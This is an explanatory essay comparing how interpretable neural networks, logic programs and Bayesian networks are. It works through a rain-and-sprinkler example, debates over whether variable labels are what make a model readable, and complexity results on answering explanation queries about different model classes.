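# Are neural networks less interpretable than logic and probabilistic models, and how can their features be identified?

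## What kinds of model are compared, and what does it mean to interpret one?

Interpretability is the study of how people can understand what a computer model does and why. A model here is a procedure that takes in facts about a case and returns a conclusion, such as the chance that a scan shows a tumor or that a borrower will repay. For much of the history of artificial intelligence, people wrote these procedures by hand, so at least their authors could read them. In neural networks, which now dominate the field, a training process sets the internal numbers, often billions of them, without labels to explain what they mean.

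Neural networks have a reputation as black boxes, while logic programs and Bayesian networks have a reputation for being readable. People disagree about how much of that difference is real, and about whether anyone can make a neural network readable after training by finding its "features", the units of what it represents. Researchers define "feature" in several incompatible ways. The comparison is easier to follow with a problem small enough for all three kinds of model. The usual example comes from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who coined the term "Bayesian network" in 1985. In it, the season affects whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler runs, rain or the sprinkler wets the pavement, and wet pavement may be slippery.

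### A logic program

A logic program consists of facts and rules. Three rules cover most of the pavement example: the pavement is wet if it rained; the pavement is wet if the sprinkler ran; the pavement is slippery if it is wet. Given the fact that the sprinkler ran, a general-purpose inference engine applies the second rule, then the third, and derives that the pavement is slippery. The engine contains no information about pavements. Darwiche's *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* keeps this separation between knowledge base and reasoner, but replaces the rules with a Bayesian network and logical deduction with the laws of probability.

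One reason to make that swap is that strict rules handle exceptions badly. Pearl gives an example in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*. If my neighbor's roof gets wet whenever mine does, and my roof gets wet when I hose it, then hosing my roof wets my neighbor's. Each premise sounds fine, but the conclusion is absurd. A modeler could repair the first premise by listing its exceptions, but the list has no obvious end, and with probabilities the modeler doesn't have to write it.

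### A Bayesian network

A Bayesian network has variables, arrows between them that never form a loop, and a table for each variable. The table gives the probability of each value of the variable for every combination of values of its "parents", the variables with arrows pointing into it. As Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, sets out, the probability of any complete state of affairs is then the product of one entry from each table:

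P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

The bar means "given". A missing arrow also represents an assumption. No arrow runs from season to slippery, which means that once someone knows whether the pavement is wet, knowing the season doesn't help them predict whether it is slippery.

*An introduction to graphical models* (Murphy, 2001) gives full tables for a nearly identical network, which has cloudiness instead of season and no variable for slipperiness. The table below uses Murphy's numbers, with his cloudy case as a rainy season, and an invented entry for slipperiness.

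| Variable | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rainy season | 0.5 |
| Sprinkler on | 0.1 in the rainy season, 0.5 in the dry season |
| Rain | 0.8 in the rainy season, 0.2 in the dry season |
| Wet pavement | 0.99 with both rain and sprinkler, 0.9 with either alone, 0 with neither |
| Slippery pavement | 0.7 if wet, 0 if dry |

That makes eleven numbers, counting separately the two cases where only one cause is present. A model that didn't use the arrows would need 31, one fewer than the 32 possible states of five yes-or-no variables.

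Now suppose someone looks out and sees wet pavement. Did it rain? The network gives the answer by adding up every way the pavement could have become wet:

| Season | Sprinkler | Rain | Probability of this case | Probability of this case and wet pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | on | yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.0396 |
| Rainy | on | no | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 0.0090 |
| Rainy | off | yes | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 | 0.3240 |
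| Dry | on | yes | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.0495 |
| Dry | on | no | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.1800 |
| Dry | off | yes | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.0450 |

The last column adds up to 0.6471, the overall probability of wet pavement. The four rows with rain add up to 0.4581. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.708, which matches the figure in Murphy's worked example. Before anyone looked outside, the probability of rain was 0.5. The same sum for the sprinkler gives 0.430, up from 0.3. (The two exceed 1 together because both can happen on the same day.)

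The same tables can be used for other queries. If a neighbor confirms that it rained, the probability that the sprinkler was on falls from 0.430 to 0.19, since the rain already accounts for the wetness. Pearl's chapter calls this pattern explaining away. The arrows also let the modeler distinguish seeing from doing, as the textbook section *Probabilistic Causal Models* does with a version of this network. Seeing the sprinkler on suggests a dry season, so the probability of rain drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Switching it on gives no evidence about the season, so the modeler represents that act by deleting the arrow from season to sprinkler, and the probability of rain stays at 0.5.

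### A neural network

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and a fixed offset, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input.

To build a small network that estimates the chance of rain, one could first simulate 100,000 days from the tables above and record all five variables for each day. For every day, the program hides the rain entry and a random selection of the other four. Each of those four becomes two inputs, one marking whether it is visible and one giving its value, so the network has eight inputs. With a hidden layer of eight units and one output unit that converts its total to a number between 0 and 1, the network has 81 adjustable numbers, which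 start at random values.

Training then goes through the days. For each day, the network outputs a number p, and the penalty is −log p if it rained and −log(1 − p) if it did not. The training algorithm shifts each of the 81 numbers slightly in whichever direction lowers the penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times. Averaged over many days, the penalty is smallest when p equals the actual frequency of rain among days with the same inputs. So for days on which the record shows only that the pavement was wet, the best output is 0.708, and a well-trained network should come close to it without any of its 81 numbers having to represent the chance that rain wets the pavement.

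Pearl groups logic and rule-based systems with neural networks, rather than separating "symbolic" systems from "neural" ones. He considers all three to be models of the reasoning process, and a Bayesian network to be a model of the environment. In the pavement example, the Bayesian network's tables describe the street, and we can use them to answer any query about it. The trained neural network maps evidence to a probability of rain, and would need another output and more training to give a probability for the season.

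### Two contrasts that people run together

The familiar comparison sets a small Bayesian network that someone drew against a large neural network that someone trained. Those models differ in form, one structured and one neural. They also differ in origin. A person chose the variables and connections of the first, which makes it a hand-specified model, while fitting to data set the internal parts of the second, which makes it a learned model. Form and origin can vary independently:

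| | Hand-specified | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | The three pavement rules; the Bayesian network with tables that a person wrote down | A Bayesian network whose tables, or even arrows, come from records |
| Neural | A single unit with numbers worked out on paper | The 81-number network trained on simulated days |

If a household keeps a diary of all five variables, the Bayesian network's tables can be learned by counting. The entry for wet pavement after rain with the sprinkler off is the fraction of such days on which the pavement was wet. Murphy sorts the harder cases by whether the modeler already has the arrows and whether the data cover every variable. Counting no longer works when a variable is latent, meaning it is missing from all the records. The usual replacement is expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating the missing values and refitting the tables.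 If the arrows are unknown as well, a program has to search through possible graphs.

Data may also not be enough to determine which graph is right. Pearl points out in his chapter that a network with the arrow from season to rain reversed can match exactly the same observations, so a diary of any length would not be enough to distinguish the two without an experiment or information about timing. This is a small failure of identifiability, meaning that more than one answer fits the available data and assumptions equally well.

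Hand-specified neural networks are rarer, but a single unit can solve the pavement problem. Its only input is 1 for wet pavement and 0 for dry. The unit multiplies the input by a weight of 2.89, adds an offset of −2.00, and converts the total x into a probability with the standard formula 1/(1 + e^−x). The result is about 0.12 for dry pavement and 0.71 for wet, which are the right answers to two decimal places. The weight and offset were calculated from the tables, without training.

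Real systems also mix the categories. Reiter (2021), in *Bayesian vs Neural Networks*, values Bayesian networks in medicine partly because a builder can fit some parts to data and take others from clinical trials or expert judgment. Murphy notes that a neural network can replace one of the probability tables inside a larger graph.

### What "interpretable" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers routinely called their models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished several things they might have meant.

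The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction. The hand calculation above shows that the pavement network qualifies. Taken literally, the definition also covers the 81-number neural network, which needs 72 multiplications and some additions, a tedious half hour with a calculator. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human patience and memory vary only so much, and any kind of model exceeds them at some size. He also notes that a large model can take little work to step through for a single prediction. A decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) may have a huge number of branches, while any one case follows a single short path.

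A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, even if the whole model would take a long time to work through. For example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". In the pavement network, 0.9 is the chance that rain alone wets the pavement, but the weight from the third input to the fifth hidden unit of the trained neural network has no such explanation. Lipton warns against trusting these explanations too readily. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

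Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, which predicts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, one can prove that training converges to a single solution. There is no such guarantee in advance for deep neural networks, which have many layers. Algorithmic transparency depends more on how a model was obtained than on its form. Counting entries in a diary gives one well-understood answer, expectation maximization with latent variables can stop at different answers from different starting points, and a model specified entirely by hand has no training to understand. The term's meaning has since shifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's three kinds of transparency, but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical path from input to output can be examined.

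Lipton contrasts these three with post hoc explanations, which are given after the fact, such as a sentence of justification, a heat map of the pixels that most affected the output, or a list of similar past cases. People's accounts of their own decisions are also post hoc, and they may have little to do with how the brain reached the decision. Machine explanations carry the same risk. Lipton describes a model that learned to explain a game-playing program in words by imitating explanations from human players, and its output could be plausible without being faithful.

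Some later work arranges the senses in a hierarchy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats any simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions, because a person can work through the 81-number network without being able to explain a single weight. The senses can be measured separately, but researchers have to devise the tests. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves within an interval.

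Lipton used these distinctions against the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He notes that the credit-scoring company FICO cited interpretability as a reason for building its scores with logistic regression, a linear method. He grants that linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but argues that one with thousands of inputs is no longer simulatable. In the later journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he adds that linear models often match deep networks only when engineers give them heavily processed inputs, which makes them less decomposable. Deep networks tend to take raw or lightly processed inputs that still mean something to a person, and they learn internal representations that lend themselves to post hoc explanation. The argument shows that the blanket claim fails. It is weaker as a defense of deep networks, because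 intelligible inputs don't make the weights and activations between input and output any easier to understand, and those are what most people have in mind when they call a network opaque.

The later debate over structured and neural models is mostly about decomposability, followed closely by simulatability. Reiter defends Bayesian networks on the grounds that a builder can tell doctors and regulators what each part does and what evidence supports it. He calls such models transparent but not intuitive, and does not claim that people find their reasoning easy. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth argues that structured models look readable largely because of their labels. He also wants parts with meanings, but the meanings must remain when the names are removed. One reviewer of the essay objected that a model with 5 unlabeled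 parameters is plainly easier to understand than one with 5,000, which is a point about simulatability. The search for features inside trained networks is post hoc in timing, since it begins after training, but its aim is decomposability. Lipton allowed for such cases when he wrote that his division between transparency and post hoc explanation was not absolute.

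## Does naming a model's variables make it interpretable?

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth argues that structured models owe their readability to labels. He starts with the pavement diagram, whose mathematics doesn't depend on the words "season", "rain" and "sprinkler". The calculation uses the table entries, so a program that stored rain under any other name would still return 0.708 for a wet pavement.

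Wentworth holds that interpretability is exactly about connecting a model's symbols to real objects. He expects readers to object that causal diagrams were never meant to do this, and he agrees that they weren't. His example of success is a neuron in an image-recognition network that robustly activates in response to trees. The equivalent task for a diagram would be to cover the labels, pick a node, and work out what in the world it corresponds to. He concludes that this is basically the same problem, and that nobody is any better at solving it for diagrams than for neural networks.

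Suppose one image model is a Bayesian network with a node called "tree" and another is a neural network with a neuron that seems to detect trees. We would test both the same way, by running thousands of photographs through each model and checking whether the node's probability, or the neuron's activation, is high for trees and low for everything else, including lampposts and broccoli. The label "tree" gives us a hypothesis to test, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true. Wentworth admits that the word "robustly" hides a lot of difficulty and that single neurons are probably the wrong things to examine. He also suggests that we may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, because nobody mistakes a mass of unlabeled units for something they understand.

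### The pavement network without its names

The network below is the pavement network from the previous section, with a random string in place of each name, and 1 and 0 in place of values such as "rainy" and "dry".

| Variable | Probability that it equals 1 |
|---|---|
| VOK | 0.5 |
| TEZ | 0.1 if VOK is 1, 0.5 if VOK is 0 |
| HUD | 0.8 if VOK is 1, 0.2 if VOK is 0 |
| BIM | 0.99 if TEZ and HUD are both 1, 0.9 if only one of them is, 0 if neither is |
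| RAQ | 0.7 if BIM is 1, 0 if BIM is 0 |

A reader who has never heard of the sprinkler can still work out quite a lot:

- Every probability comes out as before, and when BIM is 1, HUD still explains away TEZ.
- TEZ and HUD tend to avoid each other. Both are 1 in 9% of cases, against 15% if they were unrelated, and VOK accounts for all of the difference.
- Either TEZ or HUD is usually enough to produce BIM. The 0.99 equals 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, which is what one would expect if each of them failed one time in ten, independently of the other.
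- RAQ depends directly only on BIM and never happens without it.
- If the arrows stand for causes, the reader can still tell the effect of forcing TEZ to be 1 from the evidence of observing it.

The last item depends on being told what an arrow means. We can't tell this from the tables alone, as Pearl's point about reversed arrows showed. So "causes" is also a label, attached to the arrows instead of the nodes.

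The table doesn't show that the network is about a pavement, that each case is one day, or which garden it describes. Wentworth mentions that the same mathematics could model his sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep, and sleep affecting the next day's productivity. If VOK means winter, TEZ an overheated bedroom, HUD a missed workout, BIM a bad night and RAQ an unproductive day, no entry in the table looks odd.

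Giving the reader the original five names in scrambled order helps less than one might hope. Common sense rules out most of the 120 ways to match the names to the strings (slipperiness doesn't cause the season, for example), but two are hard to tell apart. In one, HUD is rain, TEZ is the sprinkler, and VOK is 1 in the rainy season. In the other, HUD is the sprinkler, TEZ is rain, and VOK is 1 in the dry season, when the sprinkler runs on 80% of days and it rains on 10%. Both describe an ordinary climate. A reader could decide between them by finding out whether it rains there on 50% or 30% of days, but that information has to come from outside the model.

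One reader of Wentworth's essay concluded that people were using "interpretable" to mean either that we can follow how a model's parts combine to produce an output, or that we know the parts correspond to what we think they do. The renamed network does very well in the first sense and badly in the second. Wentworth's argument is about the second, so someone who cares mainly about the first can accept everything he says about labels and still prefer the diagram.

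The disagreement was sharpest over a crude tree detector that looks for green pixels. One commenter called it interpretable but not robust, because anyone can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Another participant replied that it is not interpretable as a tree detector, because it doesn't track trees. This is partly a dispute over words. The detector can be correctly interpreted as detecting green, and a label would encourage the mistaken interpretation that it detects trees. But being able to foresee the failure is useful, and the commenter could do so only because the rule was short enough to read and "green" had a clear connection to the pixels.

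### Older versions of the complaint

Wentworth calls the names in a diagram "suggestively-named LISP tokens". The phrase goes back to a complaint in McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) about how AI researchers used Lisp, a programming language that they used for decades. Ireson-Paine, in a review of the same title, describes the three habits that McDermott ridiculed and admitted to sharing. One was the "wishful mnemonic", an identifier such as "understand" or "theorem" that describes what the programmer wants the code to do instead of what it does.

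Researchers used "is a" links to build networks of concepts. A program might link HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND this way, and its programmer might feel that it now knew something about happiness. *Truly Part of You*, on the website Read the Sequences, quotes McDermott's proposed test, in which the programmer replaces important names with gensyms, meaningless names that Lisp generates automatically, and sees whether he still admires the system. With STATE-OF-MIND renamed G1073, the program contains only the statement that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious".

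McDermott's test is easier to pass than Wentworth's. McDermott wanted to know whether a program did anything impressive without its vocabulary. The renamed pavement network still does, because it correctly revises its estimate of TEZ when HUD becomes known. The happiness link can be used for almost nothing except looking it up. Wentworth asks whether a reader could recover the vocabulary, and the pavement network fails that test. *Truly Part of You* proposes a test between these two. It notes that English names "don't grow back" if you delete them. It replaces every name, so that the statement becomes G1071(G1072, G1073), and asks whether anyone could tell if the program was about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

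Giving a model's variables random names is a good check on the story told about it, but it can also make a useful technique look dull. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a short piece that takes up McDermott's phrase, discusses the AI researcher Philip Agre and the difficulty of distinguishing methods that have real technical value but look unoriginal from methods that have an attractive story but little use. Agre's point was that a new technique usually comes with a new way of talking.

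Harnad (1990) made the more general argument in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens and explicit rules that combine them based only on their shape. A person must also be able to interpret the whole system as being about something. In a logic program, for example, the rules apply to "wet" because of how the word is spelled, and the interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

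Harnad asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, to show how little the relations between symbols determine what the symbols mean. Each entry leads only to more unfamiliar characters. He considers this difficult for someone who already speaks another language, and notes that cryptologists do something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world. He thinks it is impossible for someone with no first language. The renamed pavement network is like such a dictionary, with five entries, and the reader who used facts about rainfall to choose between two matches was drawing on knowledge of the world, as the cryptologists do.

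Unlike Wentworth, Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system itself, as thoughts do to a person. Someone trying to understand a model needs less. The meaning of "wet" can depend on our minds, as long as the variable really does correspond to whether the pavement is wet. But rules relating symbols to each other don't determine what any of them is about, which is an obstacle to answering both questions.

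Harnad suggested grounding basic symbols in detectors that pick out, from sensory input, the features that reliably distinguish (say) horses from everything that could be confused with a horse. The symbol "horse" would then be the name of what the detector responds to, and longer symbol strings would get their meaning from the basic ones. He named connectionism, the neural network research of the time, as a natural candidate for learning those detectors. This is awkward for anyone who thinks symbols are clear and neural networks are not, because the trained network was supposed to give the symbols their meaning. Wentworth's tree neuron is roughly the kind of detector Harnad was hoping for.

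But Harnad also gave a reason to think the two interpretive tasks differ. He argued that neural networks are not symbol systems, because people can interpret their internal states only one at a time, whereas an interpretation of a symbol system has to work for all the tokens and rules together. Isolated interpretations are easy to come up with. For example, we can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", although that rule isn't written anywhere inside it. In the renamed pavement network, a proposed meaning for BIM has to fit with the meanings of the other four variables, which rules out a lot of guesses. Explicit structure therefore makes the variables easier to interpret even without their original names.

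### Variables that somebody measured

The third step of Wentworth's argument, that a covered node is in the same position as a neuron, has a gap, because many variables in hand-specified networks are columns of data that somebody or something filled in. A commenter on the essay noted that in the pavement example, "season" may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a landscaping schedule or a sensor on the valve. In such cases the label is short for a procedure, which McDermott's programmer did not have for happiness. If vandals replaced every heading in the household diary with a random string, the household could restore "rain" by finding out that the entries under HUD came from the gauge by the back door.

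Another commenter went further and argued that the labels are part of the model's content, because a network with labels models a known process and one without them models an unknown process. Wentworth is right that removing the labels leaves the arithmetic unchanged, but the labels make it possible to show that the network is wrong. Someone could refute "Rain alone wets the pavement on 90% of days" by watching the pavement for a few months. Nobody can refute "HUD alone gives BIM in 90% of cases" without knowing what HUD and BIM stand for. Without labels, someone in the garden also couldn't use the network, because they wouldn't know where to enter an observation.

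The measuring procedure doesn't guarantee that a name is accurate. Leaves can block a rain gauge, and a valve sensor can show an open valve when the water main is off. But the procedure does provide a way to check the name, such as looking in the gauge. The simpler the procedure, the better the check. If the column came from a neural network that classified photographs of the yard, then the label "rain" depends on an opaque model, whatever kind of diagram it appears in.

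None of this distinguishes Bayesian networks from neural networks. The 81-number network from the previous section takes in the same diary columns, and its output is trained to match one of them, so its input and output labels are just as well supported. Its eight hidden units have no such support, but neither do the latent variables that some Bayesian networks contain.

Suppose the household never recorded whether the pavement was wet, only the season, the sprinkler, the rain and whether the pavement was slippery. A modeler who believes that wetness is the link could add an unobserved two-valued node between the causes and slipperiness, call it "wet", and fit its tables to the diary. From the original numbers, the pavement is slippery on 69.3% of days with both rain and sprinkler, on 63% of days with only one of them, and never otherwise. Here are three ways of filling in the tables that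 reproduce those figures exactly:

| Chance of slippery if the hidden node is 1 | Chance that the node is 1 with both causes | Chance that the node is 1 with one cause | What the node amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.9 | Wetness, as in the original network |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.70 | A stricter condition, perhaps "soaked" |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.63 | Slipperiness itself |

Any value from 0.693 to 1 in the first column fits the data equally well, and so does swapping the node's two values so that 1 means dry. More days in the diary wouldn't show which version is right. The modeler can write "wet" on the node, and the diagram will look like the original, but the data are equally consistent with a node that means something else. I think Wentworth's comparison is correct here, because a hidden unit in the neural network has the same identifiability problem, although a label can hide the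 problem in the Bayesian model.

The commenter who mentioned the valve sensor also pointed out that a neural network trained for accuracy may learn to override the sensor's signal when other evidence suggests that the sensor is broken. This makes the network more robust, but it may be hard to find out when and why it overrides the signal. A person writing the system by hand could also handle a broken sensor, even if the records showed no earlier failure, and a reader could find the part of the system that handles it.

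### Is learning the real cause?

One reply to *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* agrees that the form of neural networks doesn't make them less interpretable, and attributes the difficulty to learning. According to this reply, a network would be interpretable if a person chose in advance what each neuron should mean and designed the weights to make those meanings correct. The usual alternatives are easier to interpret, on this view, because they don't involve machine learning.

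A tiny network can compute whether the pavement gets wet, under the simplified assumption that rain or a sprinkler always wets it. Let r be 1 if it rained and s be 1 if the sprinkler ran, and let each be 0 otherwise. Unit A outputs r + s. Unit B outputs r + s − 1, with negative results replaced by zero. The final unit subtracts B from A. With one cause, A is 1 and B is 0, so the output is 1. With both causes, A is 2 and B is 1, so the output is again 1. With neither, all three units output 0. The designer intended A to count the causes and B to detect when both are present, and this arithmetic proves that they do. Someone who received the weights without the designer's notes could recover those meanings by trying the four possible inputs, if the inputs were still named.

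This reply is right that the familiar comparison mixes up form and origin, but "learning" is too broad a category. Filling in the pavement tables by counting diary entries is learning, and it leaves every label as well supported as before. The problem arises when training also determines what the internal variables are, as it does for the latent node and the hidden units. Another comment on the essay makes a more useful distinction between optimizing each piece to do a job that people have defined and optimizing the whole system end to end.

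Suppose an engineer trains one network to judge wetness from photographs, checks it against a moisture sensor, and feeds its output into a second network that predicts slipperiness. Each network is opaque inside, but the number passed between them has a known meaning that can be checked against the sensor. If the engineer then trains both networks together to predict slipperiness, that number no longer has to measure wetness. It may become a mixture of wetness, frost and fallen leaves, even though the code still calls it "wetness". The commenter expected that keeping the networks separate could reduce performance considerably, because end-to-end optimization is powerful.

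One participant in the discussion agreed that such differences make probabilistic models quantitatively easier to interpret, but argued that the central problem is the same for both kinds of model, because most of interpretability is working out how the internal parts correspond to the world. That seems fair for models whose internal variables come from training, but it doesn't apply to a model whose builder defined every variable and can say how to measure it.

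### Names in ordinary programs

In the comments, Wentworth said that large human-written programs are uninterpretable for the same reasons, though he admitted that this sounded a bit like trolling. Their variables drift away from what they supposedly represent, he said, and he thinks this causes many common bugs. For example, a sprinkler controller might set a variable called `pavement_is_wet` to true when the valve opens and back to false an hour later. But on a hot afternoon the pavement dries in ten minutes, and on a rainy one it is wet even if the valve never opened. The variable really means "the valve opened within the last hour", so a later programmer who trusts the name will write code that fails in the rain.

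Wentworth added that, for a system of a given size, the problem is much more severe when the system is dynamically generated than when a person writes it. Another commenter argued that, if so, he can't also claim that deep learning is no less interpretable than logic or probability, since nobody had said that the alternatives were perfectly interpretable. The commenter also thought that a mismatch caused by human error should be easier to repair than one caused by a completely opaque labeling process.

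In the sprinkler controller, a programmer can find out what `pavement_is_wet` means by searching for the two lines that set it, and can then rename the variable or connect it to a moisture sensor. The end-to-end version of the slipperiness predictor has no such lines, so the engineer has to run experiments on the number to find out what it has come to represent.

The response in the discussion was that the comparison has to be between systems that solve the same problems. Logic and probabilistic models can in principle do whatever deep learning does, but a person could not write the whole structure by hand, so an automatic process would have to generate them too. This makes the claim defensible for very capable systems, but it no longer covers the controller or most of the small diagrams that gave structured models their reputation for interpretability.

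## What does explicit structure give the reader apart from the names?

A Bayesian network comes with a known method for computing its answers, whatever its variables are called. To explain why that matters, a commenter on Wentworth's essay imagined researchers taking apart a neural network and finding that its weights carry out a textbook algorithm for inference on some enormous Bayesian network. The commenter considered this huge progress, even if nobody could say what the variables stood for. People who use a Bayesian network directly already know how it computes its answers.

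Wentworth called this a decent argument and at least partially accepted it, but he thought the comparison should be with the Bayesian network itself, not the inference procedure that runs on it. On that comparison, both models are circuits, in which each operation depends directly only on certain others.

He is right that both models restrict which quantities can influence which. But a reader can still learn from the probabilistic model's inference procedure what the intermediate numbers mean. In the pavement calculation, four rows added up to 0.4581. With the names replaced by random strings, a reader still knows that 0.4581 is the probability that HUD and BIM both equal 1. If a hidden unit of the 81-number neural network outputs 0.4581, the reader knows only which weights produced it.

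The procedure also guarantees that the answers are consistent with each other. The chance of rain is 0.708 if the pavement is wet and 0.119 if it is dry. Weighting these by the chances of wet and dry pavement, 0.6471 and 0.3529, gives 0.5, which is the chance of rain when the state of the pavement is unknown. A Bayesian network's answers always match in this way, whatever numbers are in its tables. The neural network computes its three estimates from three different inputs, and nothing in its design forces them to agree, so they will agree only as closely as training made each of them accurate.

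This guarantees consistency, which even a network with badly wrong tables would have. The commenter claimed more broadly that any structure limiting how a system computes its outputs leaves less room for dangerous computations and less for people to inspect. That seems right for the procedure, but the variables and tables of a very large network could still contain almost anything.

The commenter who distinguished optimizing separate pieces from optimizing end to end also expected structured systems to be smaller, because a system that uses most of its computation for inference and planning can have a much smaller model of the world, with simpler concepts, than a neural network that performs equally well.

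In the pavement example, a question about rain can come with evidence about the other four variables, each of which is 1, 0 or unknown. That makes 81 combinations, or 405 across the five variables one could ask about. A few of them can't occur, and the eleven table entries are enough to calculate the answers for the rest. The neural network has 81 numbers (the match is a coincidence) and covers only the questions about rain.

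The drawback is that the inference procedure must run for every question. Engineers can avoid this by training a neural network to imitate the procedure, which is effectively what training the rain predictor on simulated days did. The commenter warned that this approach has limits and brings back some of the original problems. The rain predictor contains none of the tables, so its reader again has only weights without meanings. The commenter also granted that if the probabilistic model is learned from data, its advantage is mostly one of degree and may not be large.

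### Which models are easy to question?

If explicit structure helps a reader, some questions should be easier to answer about structured models, whatever their variables are called. Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved theorems about this idea in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), for models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. They called one class of models more interpretable than another, with respect to a particular question, if answering that question takes fundamentally less computation.

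For example, a device might decide whether to warn visitors about a wet path. It first checks for rain. If it is raining, the device checks whether an awning is out, and gives a warning if not. If it isn't raining, or the awning is out, the device checks the sprinkler and gives a warning only if the sprinkler is on. This procedure is a free binary decision diagram. It works like a decision tree, except that different branches can lead to the same question. "Free" means that no question comes up twice on any route.

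Suppose that it is raining, the awning is out and the sprinkler is off, so there is no warning. Barceló and colleagues studied four questions that one can ask in such a case:

- **Minimum change required:** what is the smallest number of inputs that someone would have to flip to change the output? Here it is one, since turning on the sprinkler or retracting the awning would be enough.
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of current facts that guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are? Here it is the awning being out and the sprinkler being off.
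- **Check sufficient reason:** does a proposed set of facts guarantee the output? The sprinkler being off doesn't, because rain without an awning would still trigger a warning.
- **Count completions:** if we know only some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? With only the sprinkler known to be off, one of the four possibilities gives a warning.

To find the minimum change in a decision diagram, a program works from the bottom up, calculating at each question how many flips it would take to reach a warning from there. At the sprinkler question the answer is 1, since the sprinkler is off and has to be on. At the awning question the answer is also 1, since the program can either leave the awning out and flip the sprinkler, or flip only the awning. At the rain question, leaving the rain alone takes 1 flip in total, while flipping it takes 2, one for the rain and one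 for the sprinkler. The minimum is therefore 1.

The program handles each question once, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the diagram. The method works because the diagram is free, meaning that no route tests the same variable twice. Otherwise, the route with the lowest total might require rain at the top and no rain further down, and that total would be meaningless.

A multilayer perceptron is a neural network made of layers like the ones in the rain predictor. The same question is much harder for these networks, and Barceló and colleagues prove it by translating a known hard problem into a network. One such translation uses a garden with lamps at the junctions of its paths, where a path is lit if the lamp at either end is on. The network has one input per junction, which is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. It has one hidden unit per path, which subtracts the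 inputs for the path's two ends from 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. This hidden unit outputs 1 if the path is dark and 0 if it is lit. The output unit returns yes if all the hidden units output 0.

When every lamp is off, the network returns no, and the smallest change that flips the answer is to turn on the smallest set of lamps that lights every path. Finding that set is called the vertex cover problem, and it is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe that no such method exists. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. With 100 junctions there are about 10^30 ways to set the lamps, and no known method avoids exponential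 growth in running time for every garden.

The full set of results also includes perceptrons, which are single units that add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold:

| Question | Free binary decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
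| Check sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a coNP-complete problem, it is easy to check a counterexample but hard to show that none exists. #P-complete problems involve counting the solutions to problems in NP. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even for a machine that could solve NP problems instantly.

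Decision diagrams are easier to analyze than multilayer perceptrons in every row, and perceptrons are easier in three of the four. Exact counting is as hard for perceptrons as for multilayer perceptrons, but Barceló and colleagues show that the count can be approximated quickly for perceptrons and, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer perceptrons. Neither decision diagrams nor perceptrons are easier than the other in every row. Even for an ordinary decision tree, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete.

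They also compared shallow and deep networks. The hardness results already apply to networks with a few layers, so they used a finer theory of complexity that treats the number of permitted flips as a separate quantity. If a conjecture in that theory is true, the minimum-change question is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. This result applies only to networks whose weights have a limited number of digits.

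### What the theorems leave out

The lamp network is a strange example of an opaque model, because every unit has an exact meaning and a person could read the whole network for a small garden in a minute. The question is still hard to answer, so the complexity of answering questions about a model is different from what most people mean by readability. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they say their results are about the worst case.

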